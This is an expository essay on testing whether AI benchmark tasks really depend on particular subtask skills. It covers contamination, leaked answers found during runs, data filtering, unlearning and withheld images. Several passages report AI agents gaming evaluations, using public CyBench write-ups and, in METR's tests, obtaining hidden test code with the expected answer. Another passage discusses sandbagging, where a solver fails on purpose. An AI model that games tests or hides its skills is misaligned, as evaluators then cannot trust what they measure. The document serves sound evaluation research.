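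Agreement alone is weak evidence that a model remembered a solution, because a simple bug may have only one obvious repair. A model can also remember the idea behind a fix and word it differently each time. Song reports that the method perfectly separated memorised solutions from worked-out ones, but the study had no independent record of which solutions were memorised and judged this from the same behaviour that the method measures. The study covered only nine problems and one model, so the method's error rate remains unknown.

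One of the nine was the problem on which OpenAI had found Opus 4.5 quoting a code comment. Opus 4.6 produced five different solutions to it, each after some analysis. Song counts OpenAI's label as a false positive, but both findings may be right, because OpenAI tested a different model and tested whether it could recall the text under questioning, not whether it would use that text to solve the problem. An evaluator should therefore check the particular model in dispute rather than rely on a list of contaminated problems.

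If test items are newer than a model's training data, there is no need to check whether the model remembers their solutions. Cuadron and Gupta could not use dates this way, because only one of the 4,404 different requests in their benchmark is newer than the earliest training cutoff they compared, and none is newer than the other cutoffs. Items that are new to one model may also predate its successor's training cutoff.

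A model may score lower on fresh items because they are harder, so a drop alone doesn't show that memory had inflated the old score. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17 percent on the 110 newer problems and 47 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but the gap could come from memory, difficulty or both. A replacement benchmark can also have new faults. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that could pass an incomplete fix.

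### Answers found during the run

An agent with web access can find a solution that its model never learned. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on six medical benchmarks, mainly with an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. It distinguished three grades of leakage. In the mildest, the search results link to pages connected with the benchmark. In the next, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source but not the answer. In the most serious, the page also contains the answer.

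On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. The researchers estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4 percent across the benchmarks. On MedQA, which uses questions from medical board exams, 8 percent of the agent's provisional answers were correct just before it saw a leaked answer, and 90 percent were correct on the next turn. This jump exaggerates the effect because the researchers counted missing answers as wrong, but it is much stronger evidence that the agent relied on the leaked answers than the fact that it opened the pages containing them.

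The detector that produced these figures is fairly accurate. On one benchmark, it caught 83 percent of the answer leaks that human reviewers identified and raised no false alarms. On MedQA, about 95 percent of its alarms were correct. The effect of leaks on scores is harder to estimate. The researchers compared questions with and without leakage, assuming both groups were equally difficult, but the questions that people copy most often online may differ from the rest.

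Turning search off gives a better comparison. Wang and colleagues gave 100 MedQA questions to Gemini Deep Research, which opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of them. It scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without, so it could answer nearly all of the 60 without the leaked pages. An evaluator who threw out all 60 as unearned would greatly underestimate it. But turning search off only removes answers the agent could have found during the run, and the model may have memorised many of them in training, since MedQA dates from 2021.

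In cybersecurity tests, agents sometimes find public write-ups of the challenges. CyBench consists of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. Solvers must obtain a secret string from a vulnerable system or a set of files, and competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. The audit *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* found that 16 of 464 successful CyBench runs, or 3.4 percent, had used public write-ups. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that at least 0.3 percent of CyBench runs in CAISI's records succeeded this way. The two rates have different denominators, since the audit counted only successful runs and CAISI counted all runs. CAISI calls its figure a lower bound because its detection tool may have missed cases.

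Low rates like these suggest that average scores are little affected, but they are weak evidence about the bypass rate. An agent that can't solve a puzzle has more need of a write-up than one that can, and it might look for one every time. The agents' abilities also matter. CAISI found successful cases only for GPT-5 and o3, which were newer and more capable than most of the other agents in its records, so finding no cases among older models is weak evidence about their successors.

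An agent can also find a solution without the internet. CAISI discovered that one CyBench answer had accidentally been left in a configuration file that agents could read. An agent that comes across such a file may not realise that the answer was meant to be hidden, but this does not affect whether the measurement is valid. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, explains that validity depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent.

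### One model, three estimates

How evaluators treat such runs can change a result greatly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some runs the model uncovered information about hidden tests, and in one task it obtained hidden code containing the expected answer.

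| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have completed those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

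If an agent obtained the expected answer from a leak, an evaluator who suspects it has a hidden skill can't tell from that run whether it does. The agent could have cheated with or without the skill, so the evaluator has to remove the leak and run the task again.

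## Testing solvers that lack the skill

Even after evaluators remove every known leak, the sales agent's own runs can't show whether its forecast requires regression, because nobody knows whether the agent can fit a regression. Evaluators learn more from solvers that certainly can't fit one. They give those solvers the same folder, tools, budget and pass mark, and count how many of their forecasts are acceptable.

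One success refutes the claim that no solver could complete the task without the skill, provided that the solver really lacked the skill and didn't succeed by a lucky guess. If a solver that can't write a regression completes the task by adding up last December's receipts, and then does the same for another shop, the evaluators have found a bypass and can see how it works. A lucky guess matters less, because the dependency claim allows for some luck. Even if solvers bypass the skill in only 1 percent of runs, there is a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success in 300 runs.

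Repeated failures put an upper bound on how often a bypass works, though they can't prove that none exists. If the bypass rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, evaluators reject every q for which this chance is below 5 percent.

| Independent runs | Successes | Upper limit on q at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
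| 36 | 0 | 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

If every run fails, the limit on q is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Thirty-six failures would be just enough to bring that limit under the threshold of about 8 percent from the earlier calculation, below which we could conclude that the sales agent probably had the skill.

Independent trials are hard to obtain because an agent may behave the same way on every run. Suppose one unskilled agent in ten always uses the receipts, as in the example of the ten shops, and evaluators run five agents 60 times each. They have a 59 percent chance of picking five agents that never use the receipts. They would then record 300 failures and report a bypass rate below 1 percent, although the rate across such agents is 10 percent. Spreading the 300 runs over many different solvers, with a few runs each, makes this error less likely.

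The limit also applies only under the conditions tested, so a limit measured on single runs doesn't hold if graders count the best of many attempts. And the failures must come from the missing skill. If a solver fails 300 times because it can't open the files, those failures don't show whether forecasting requires regression.

### Prerequisites in the classroom

Educational psychologists have also asked whether a pupil needs one skill to have another. Gagné (1968), in *Learning Hierarchies*, described how to break a school task into subordinate skills by repeatedly asking what a learner would already have to be able to do to learn the task from spoken or written directions alone. For writing a formula for the sum of a number series, he found nine such skills, including filling in missing numbers in equations.

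He then tested seven learners. Two had all the subordinate skills but could not do the final task, and the other five lacked two to four of them. After each learner was taught any missing skills and given directions for the final task, six of the seven could do it.

This is good evidence that the skills and directions together were enough. It is weaker evidence that the learners needed the skills, because even the two who had every skill couldn't do the final task before they received the directions. To test whether the skills were necessary, Gagné would have had to give the directions to some learners who still lacked a skill.

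Gagné wrote that a learner might skip some skills in a hierarchy, or use an ability from a different field that the hierarchy leaves out. His hierarchies also concern *learning* a task, and a person may need a skill to learn a task but not to do it afterwards. A definition by the psychologist Lauren Resnick, quoted in *A Study Investigating a Hierarchical Model Relating to Stoichiometric Calculations* (Whelan, 1982), is closer to the dependency claim. It says that two tasks are hierarchically related if one is harder and anyone who can do it can reliably be expected to do the easier one.

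Under that definition, a person who can do the harder task but not the easier one is a counterexample. But some apparent counterexamples are measurement errors. If 100 people all have the easier skill and answer each question on it correctly 90 percent of the time, about ten of them will appear to lack it if each gets one question. If each gets two questions, only about one person will miss both.

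White and Clark, in *A test of inclusion which allows for errors of measurement* (1973), derived a statistical test of whether everyone who has one skill also has the other. The test uses two or three questions per skill and allows for errors in the answers. Owston (1979), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to the "Test of Inclusion"*, showed how to estimate the share of the population that has only the higher skill. That share is closely related to the bypass rate q, but q is a fraction of only those who lack the lower skill.

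Whelan applied White and Clark's test and two other statistical methods to data from 237 pupils learning to calculate quantities in chemical reactions. The results did not support the hierarchy he had proposed, but they supported an alternative that kept eight of its nine skills. One relationship in the alternative seemed illogical. It involved three skills: finding the mass of a mole (a chemist's standard count of particles), converting mass to moles, and converting moles to mass. When Whelan collected more data on these skills, his original ordering turned out to be right. A statistical test of prerequisites can therefore produce a false dependency, so an implausible dependency is worth testing again.

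Allowing for accidental errors doesn't account for sandbagging, where a solver fails on purpose. An agent that hides its regression skill by failing the component test, but still forecasts well, looks like a counterexample to the claim that forecasting requires that skill. If solvers might be sandbagging, evaluators therefore can't rely on component tests alone to choose the ones that lack the skill.

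Representing Gagné's alternative routes requires a model that allows more than one route. Diagnostic models in educational measurement estimate which skills people have from their patterns of right and wrong answers. In a simple version, each item has a list of required skills. Someone with all of them answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Anyone else answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a correct guess, which corresponds to the bypass rate. Other versions allow several strategies, each with its own list, and a person needs only the skills on one list. If the lists for the sales task include adding up receipts, a forecast made that way counts as competence rather than a guess. But someone has to write the lists, and the only sign of a missing strategy will be an unusually high g.

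### How general ability imitates a dependency

Suppose evaluators test 200 solvers on both regression and forecasting.

| | Good forecast | Bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Can fit regressions | 82 | 18 |
| Cannot fit regressions | 18 | 82 |

Solvers who can fit regressions can forecast much better than solvers who can't, even when regression makes no difference to forecasting. Suppose half the solvers are strong and half are weak. Of the strong solvers, 90 percent can fit regressions and 90 percent forecast well, and neither ability affects the other. For the weak solvers, both figures are 10 percent. Overall, solvers with the regression skill then succeed at forecasting 82 percent of the time, and solvers without it succeed 18 percent of the time.

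| | Can fit regressions: good / bad forecast | Cannot fit regressions: good / bad forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 strong solvers | 81 / 9 | 9 / 1 |
| 100 weak solvers | 1 / 9 | 9 / 81 |

Strong solvers forecast equally well with and without regression, and so do weak solvers. The skill appears to matter only because strong solvers tend to have it and also tend to do well at everything else. The bypass rate of 18 percent is a weighted average of 90 percent for strong solvers and 10 percent for weak ones.

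This happened in a study of school arithmetic. Phillips and Kane (1974), in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, examined an index that Gagné had used to check whether one skill comes before another:

P = (passed both + failed both) / (passed both + failed both + passed only the higher)

The researchers divided whole-number addition into 33 levels and wrote three questions for each. They gave the questions in their logical order to one set of 111 children, and in a largely random order to another. An index value of about 0.90 or more counted as confirmation. The index averaged 0.97 for neighbouring levels in the logical order and 0.96 in the random one.

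So the index confirmed an order that was mostly arbitrary. A child who can do all 33 levels fits any order, and a child who can do neither level in a pair also counts as evidence for that pair's order. The invented sales figures pass the same check, with P = 164/182, or 0.90, although regression contributes nothing to the forecasts.

To avoid being misled, evaluators can compare solvers of similar general ability, but strong solvers that lack the skill are often rare. In the example, only ten of the 100 strong solvers can't fit regressions. If the sample misses those ten, evaluators will estimate the bypass rate from weak solvers alone and get 10 percent, when the rate for strong solvers is 90 percent.

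### Models trained without the knowledge

AI researchers can sometimes make a solver that lacks the skill by training two models in the same way but withholding one subject from one of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld biology that could help someone develop a weapon. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in the final stage. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on the same total amount of text, because the filtered models trained on part of their text again to make up the difference.

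The scores below come from EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the research group published the models. The two biology tests cover the withheld knowledge, and guessing would score about 25 percent. In the cloze version, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. MMLU tests general knowledge and HellaSwag tests common sense. Circuit breaking suppresses a model's knowledge of a subject after training.

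| Model | Biology, cloze | Biology, multiple choice | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 43.0% | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| Strict filter | 24.4% | 35.4% | 43.2% | 55.9% |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | 29.1% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 50.5% |

The filtered model is close to the unfiltered one in general ability, which largely removes the confusion that Phillips and Kane found. It's less clear how completely the filtered model lacks the knowledge. It does no better than chance on the cloze test but still scores 35 percent on the multiple-choice test. Some of that score may come from clues in how the questions are written, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but other clues may remain.

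The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered model scored near chance without the abstract but nearly matched the unfiltered model when both were given it, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's own summary of the work.

This shows that the filtered model failed without the abstract because it lacked the facts, since it could evidently read the questions and choose an answer. It also reveals a bypass, because a model that never learned the biology can complete any composite task that provides the right paper or a search engine that finds it. Success on such a task is therefore poor evidence of what the model knows.

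Restoring the missing data can also confirm that its absence caused a failure. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) did this with models that predict laboratory measurements of proteins. On viral proteins, the correlation between predicted and measured rankings was 0.116 lower for a model trained on filtered data than for one trained on unfiltered data. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included viral data reduced the gap to 0.063. When the researchers trained the filtered model on all the withheld data before fine-tuning, no measurable gap remained.

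Filtering can also leave enough text behind for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from snippets quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology questions. As the researchers removed more text, however, their mid-sized models also became worse at predicting biology papers, though token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did for the same effect on medicine.

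These experiments mostly withheld facts, whereas a subtask skill is an ability to do something. Gagné came to regard this difference as crucial. One of his students drew up a plausible hierarchy for teaching children to forecast the weather, but the children learned little from it, and Gagné concluded that it listed what they should know instead of what they should be able to do. Regression would also be harder to filter out than facts about viruses. It appears throughout statistics, economics and ordinary code, so removing it would also remove much of what a model needs to read the shop's records. A model that still knew calculus might also work out regression for itself.

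### Skills that are suppressed or damaged

Training a new model is expensive, so evaluators may prefer to make an existing one unlearn the skill. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled on a forbidden subject but unchanged on others.

O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge, although it looks about as effective as filtering in the table above. When they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles that contained no specialist biology, the circuit-broken model quickly recovered its biology scores, while the filtered models did not improve. The filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the subject that had been filtered out.

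An evaluator who uses a suppressed model to estimate the bypass rate can get a figure that is too high or too low. The suppression may work on short questions but fail in a long task that looks different, much as the password-locked models in the auditing game performed well when their input contained the password. The model would then use the skill to complete the composite task, and the evaluator would wrongly count this as a bypass.

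Suppressing a skill can also block methods that a solver without the skill could use. When O'Brien and colleagues put the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, but filtered models with added circuit breaking resisted answering. A person who doesn't know the biology can still read an abstract, so the circuit-broken models are poor stand-ins for a solver that merely lacks the knowledge. An evaluator who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the open-book test requires prior knowledge, even though the filtered models could use the answer in the prompt without it.

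Damage to other skills has a similar effect. Circuit breaking lowered the unfiltered model's HellaSwag score by five points, and a composite task may depend on the common sense that HellaSwag measures. Before counting such a model's failures, evaluators should check that it can still do every other subtask. For the sales task, they could test whether it reads files, cleans records and reports numbers as well as it did before the unlearning.

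### Taking away a skill document

Software developers now give agents *skill documents*, which are folders of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, for a particular kind of work. A skill document is much easier to remove than an ability, and several researchers have compared agents with and without them.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, wanted tasks on which agents depend on the right document, so that they could study how well agents use it. They ran five strong agents on each candidate task and kept it only if it met three conditions:

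- agents without the document succeeded at most 30 percent of the time;
- the document raised the success rate by at least 40 percentage points;
- successful runs with the document covered at least 70 percent of its key steps.

On the selected test tasks, agents succeeded 17 percent of the time without the document and 68 percent with it. On the larger collection the researchers started with, the figures were 34 and 47 percent.

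This filter is sensible for their purpose, but it would be a lenient test of a dependency claim because it accepts a task that agents complete without the document in three runs out of ten. The third condition shows that successful agents followed the steps, but not that the steps were necessary for success.

Choosing tasks by their results can also make them seem to depend on the skill more than they do. If agents complete a task 30 percent of the time without help, they have about a one-in-three chance of failing three runs in a row, so evaluators who keep only tasks with no successes will keep many such tasks. Zhang and Long (2026) show how large this effect can be in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* They selected cases in which a document seemed to lower an agent's score. The average loss was 56 points in the runs used for selection, but 10 points in runs they had set aside. Evaluators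 who select composites because unskilled solvers failed them should run those solvers again before reporting a bypass rate.

Zhang and Long audited SkillsBench, the collection from which Zhu and colleagues drew their tasks. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks and found that documents written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Zhang and Long found that part of this gain came from grading rules in the documents rather than know-how. On three tasks, the document contained a grading rule that the instructions had left out, and agents passed 5 percent of the time without the document and 80 percent with it.

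One task asked for the distance from an earthquake to the edge of a tectonic plate. The grader accepted only answers within 10 metres of its own, which depended on a map projection specified only in the document. Zhang and Long tried three ways of measuring the distance. All three identified the same earthquake but gave distances of about 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres, and only the middle one passed. Another task required agents to write spreadsheet formulas. The grader read only the results stored in the file, so a workbook with correct formulas failed half the tests if nobody had recalculated it before saving. A third task asked about floods without specifying how high the water had to be.

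Without the document, a skilled geographer could have failed the earthquake task as easily as an agent that knew no geography. The low pass rate shows that solvers needed the document, or the one fact in it, but is little evidence that they needed an ability. Removing a document doesn't remove an ability the model already has, and supplying one may give the model a ready-made script that does the work. The success rate without a document should not be used to estimate q, which concerns solvers that can't do the subtask.

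The audit doesn't show how much of the 75-point gain came from the missing rules, because the documents also contained ordinary guidance. Zhang and Long wrote corrected instructions for all three tasks but did not run agents on the corrected versions. Excluding the three tasks lowers the average gain in their data only from 18.7 to 16.1 points, so most of the benefit of documents comes from other tasks.

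The "without" condition was not always free of skill documents either. The benchmark's maintainers examined the opening instructions of six of these runs, and in four of them the agent software still listed 48 built-in skill documents. Evaluators should check what a solver received before saying that it lacked something.

### When the suspect is stronger than the controls

The most serious problem with all these tests is that the suspected agent may be more capable than the solvers that failed, and so better able to find a way around a missing skill. Three hundred failures by small models may show only that small models don't think of using the receipts. Evaluators also tend to suspect the strongest models, for which they have the fewest equally capable solvers that lack the skill. SkillsBench shows that a solver's strength can matter a great deal, with pass rates on the same 87 tasks, without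 skill documents, ranging from 16 percent for the weakest combination of model and software to 51.5 percent for the best.

The sales agent might itself be the first solver to find a bypass, and past failures by weaker solvers can't rule that out.

The best reply is to test a control model as strong as the suspect model. A developer could train a second copy of its model without the relevant data, as O'Brien and colleagues did on a small scale. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that this might work better as models grow. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the gap was smaller for smaller models. But the filtered models still improved at medicine with size, though more slowly than unfiltered ones, and all were tiny by 2026 standards. Few developers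 would pay to train a frontier model twice to settle one accusation.

It takes less work to test several solvers that lack the skill, each stronger than the last, and look for a trend. If three of them succeed in 0, 2 and 9 of 100 runs, evaluators should expect a still stronger agent to succeed more often. If all three fail every time, the claim that the task requires the skill is better supported, though a new ability could still let a stronger agent complete the task without it.

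Evaluators can also search for bypasses directly by asking experts in both forecasting and regression, as well as other strong models, to make the forecast without a regression. These solvers have the skill, so their success rate doesn't estimate q, but any route they find that an unskilled solver could follow counts against the claim. If they fail, that is more reassuring than a weak model's failure, because they understand the task well enough to be more likely to find a bypass if one exists.

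If none of this is possible, evaluators can restrict the claim to solvers no stronger than the ones they tested. The narrower claim may be well supported, but it doesn't cover a stronger sales agent, so an accusation against that agent would need other evidence.

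## Changing what the solver is given

Evaluators who have no equally strong control can still compare the sales agent with itself by changing only what it receives. They can withhold the records that a regression would need, or supply the result of a subtask, such as a finished regression equation, and then see how the forecast changes.

Evaluators might withhold the records by replacing the till receipts with two numbers, last December's total and the growth in sales since then. These are too few to fit a useful regression. If the agent still forecasts well, it doesn't need a regression, because it could have calculated both numbers from the original receipts with simple arithmetic. If it fails, the evaluators learn less, because it may have needed a regression or something else in the receipts, or it may have failed on purpose.

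### Image questions without the images

Researchers have extensively used this kind of test on questions about images, withholding the image from the model. Any correct answer the model gives must then come from something other than the image.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models of the time on six widely used benchmarks, once with the images or video frames and once without. The prompts stayed the same, so they still instructed the models to answer from the image. Without the visual input, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. On individual benchmarks they kept 60 to 99 percent, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

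The models often didn't mention that anything was missing. In a separate test of 200 questions about images that did not exist, they confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. For example, Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan, though neither image existed.

Keeping 70 to 80 percent of accuracy doesn't mean that 70 to 80 percent of the questions are answerable without vision, because lucky guesses count too. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 80 percent on them with images and tosses a coin without them will score 50 percent, and so keep 63 percent of its accuracy while knowing nothing. Subtracting the chance score from both results gives a fairer measure:

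share kept above chance = (score without images − chance) / (score with images − chance)

Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to calculate this for GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Chance | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
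| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |

By this measure, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its performance. It scored more than 20 points above chance on over a thousand questions in each benchmark, which is too large a margin to be luck. GPT-5.1 therefore doesn't need vision to answer many of these questions.

The scores don't show that the models ignored the images when they had them, because a model may use an image that it doesn't need. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) note in *Mirage Probes* that the output alone can't reveal whether a model that had the image used it. They suggest that a model without the image sometimes answers from the wording of the question alone, and sometimes forms an internal substitute for the image and answers as if it had seen it. Both are bypasses, but removing clues from the wording would probably prevent only the first.

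### Hints, guesses and refusals

The estimate also depends on what evaluators tell the model. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this instruction in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in 5. Test designers commonly use this instruction to screen out questions that don't need an image, so they may miss some bypasses.

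Training on similar questions can raise the bypass rate much further. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models, which were given the X-rays, and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

One repair is to delete every question that a model answers correctly without the image, but this also deletes questions that the model guessed correctly. The researchers used three models. If each picks at random from five options, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one is right, so the filter would discard about half of the questions even if all of them required vision. It actually discarded 77 percent of the microscopy questions.

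On the 240 microscopy questions that remained after filtering, GPT-5.1 scored 15 percent with the images, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. The filter had kept questions that models had guessed wrong from the text, so a model that still relied on the text would do worse than chance. Evaluators can reduce this distortion by asking each question several times and deleting only those that models answer correctly more often than chance would explain.

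Other questions seem to depend much more on their images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from public benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. They then tested six open-weight models with and without the images. Without the images, accuracy fell to roughly 1 to 9 percent on every type of question, including the benchmarks' original questions, on which the models had scored 40 to 69 percent with the images.

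Random guessing on four-option questions would score 25 percent, so either these questions were hard to guess correctly or the models often didn't guess. A model that notices the missing image and asks for it scores zero, even on a question it could have answered from the text.

The low scores are good evidence that these six models needed the images, but weaker evidence that more capable models would. The largest of the six had 11 billion parameters, and Singla and colleagues did not run the test on proprietary models, partly because of the cost. The leading models in *Mirage* may be better than these six at finding clues in the text. Most of the questions in *Mirage* also came with answer options, which can contain clues.

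Refusals will distort these tests more if developers train models to notice missing images. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, 2026) did this by pairing each training question with four inputs: the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the rate of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. A model trained this way would score close to zero without images, however well it could have guessed. Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers and repeat the test with an instruction to guess.

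How much a model needs the image also varies by subject. Before training any models, Ahmed and colleagues measured how much the image added to accuracy in ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents. The gain ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points. An average over a mixed benchmark can therefore hide the fact that some questions almost always require the image and others almost never do.

### Needing the picture but not the object

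A task can require its input without requiring the skill evaluators have in mind. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models whether an object appeared in a picture. All seven scored near chance without the picture, so they needed it.

The researchers then blacked out the object in pictures that contained it. On POPE, their main benchmark, the models had answered yes for 93 to 99 percent of the original pictures, and they still answered yes for 67 to 94 percent of the altered ones. The outline of the blacked-out area may have revealed the object, but when a black rectangle covered the outline too, the models answered yes for 44 to 84 percent. When another object replaced the original one, the six models tested still answered yes for 27 to 63 percent.

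A general bias toward answering yes can't explain much of this, because the models showed little bias toward either answer without a picture. They probably inferred the object from its surroundings, as a person might assume that a baseball player has a glove.

Withholding the whole picture would support the claim that these questions require a picture, but not that they require recognising the object. Similarly, taking away the sales agent's entire folder would ruin its forecast whatever method it used. Evaluators learn more if they remove only what a regression needs and leave what other methods need.

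### Supplying the result of a subtask

Evaluators can also do one of the subtasks for the solver. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called CADET for this purpose. It contains ten composite tasks about images and videos, divided into 46 subtasks with more than 33,000 questions.

For each composite, a graph of prerequisites shows which steps need information from others. In one task, a model has to add up the dice in a picture. It must detect the dice, find the top face of each, count the dots and add the totals. Counting the dots depends on finding the top face, and the final sum depends on all three earlier steps. The graph doesn't show alternative ways to complete the task.

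Each prerequisite can be in one of three states. The prompt contains a correct answer to it, an incorrect answer, or nothing. "Nothing" doesn't mean that the model lacks the result, because it may work the result out for itself. Hu and colleagues define three measures of how well a model does a step:

- *natural capability* is its accuracy with nothing supplied;
- *intrinsic capability* is its accuracy with correct answers to all the prerequisites;
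- *resilience capability* is its accuracy with incorrect answers to all of them.

The table gives averages across 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the 30 steps that have prerequisites. "Cognitive" steps include counting, arithmetic and identifying causes.

| Kind of step | Natural | Intrinsic | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
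| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The models looked worst at cognitive steps, but giving them correct prerequisites removed just over half of those errors, so many had come from earlier mistakes, such as misreading the picture. The same change left about three quarters of the errors on spatial and temporal steps.

### Measuring one prerequisite at a time

To measure the effect of a single prerequisite, Hu and colleagues define an N-Score, for necessity, and an S-Score, for sufficiency. Let a and a′ be two of the three states, and let P be the probability that the final answer is correct:

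N = max(0, [P(all in a) − P(this one in a′, the rest in a)] / P(all in a))

S = max(0, [P(this one in a, the rest in a′) − P(all in a′)] / [1 − P(all in a′)])

Suppose a means "correct answer supplied" and a′ means "nothing supplied". The N-Score then starts with every answer supplied and measures what fraction of the successes disappears when one answer is left out. The S-Score starts with nothing supplied and measures what fraction of the failures disappears when one answer is added.

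In one CADET task, models have to put several camera views in the order in which they occurred. Supplying the answer about the cameras' viewpoints raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, so

S = (0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.38 / 0.73 ≈ 0.52

The supplied answer rescued at least 52 percent of the failures, and possibly as many as 89 percent. In 100 attempts, the model would succeed 27 times without the answer and 65 times with it, a net gain of 38, so the answer must have rescued at least 38 of the 73 failures. But the extra text might also spoil some attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, for instance by distracting the model. If it spoiled 5, it must have rescued 43. If it spoiled all 27, it must have rescued 65 of the 73.

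The N-Score is a lower bound for the same reason. Leaving out an answer may turn some failures into successes while turning successes into failures. Both scores would be exact if better information never hurt and worse information never helped. Hu and colleagues don't assume this, and their results contradict it. Incorrect answers made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial steps and 11 of them worse at temporal steps, but made 10 of the 12 better at cognitive steps.

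An incorrect answer might help because its accompanying question reminds the model of a step it should take. To test this, the researchers gave two of the models the questions without any answers. Average accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.58 with the questions alone and to 0.71 when the prompt also contained the correct answers in words, so the questions account for only part of the benefit of correct answers. The researchers also chose incorrect numbers close to the correct ones, so some may have been useful as rough estimates.

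In a task where the model follows rules for many steps, giving it incorrect answers to questions about earlier steps eventually helped it choose its next action about as much as giving it correct ones. So if a correct answer improves a model's performance, evaluators can't assume that the answer's content caused the improvement. They should also test the model with the question alone and with an incorrect answer.

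Supplying only the most useful prerequisite of each task produced 84 percent of the gain from supplying all of them. This was rarely the prerequisite that the models did worst on when tested separately. In the tasks with the most prerequisites, supplying the most useful one produced 76 percent of the full gain, while supplying the one the models did worst on produced only 36 percent. A poor score on a component test is therefore a bad guide to how much the composite task depends on that subtask.

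The method is practical for small graphs. For a task with five prerequisites, comparing correct answers with missing ones takes 12 runs per item, and the full set of comparisons with incorrect answers takes 33.

### Needing a result and needing a skill

CADET does not test whether its composites require the subtask skills. The researchers judged in advance which information each task needs, and they don't claim that their graphs are complete. A low N-Score may mean that the result is unimportant, or that the model can work it out unaided or infer it from the other answers.

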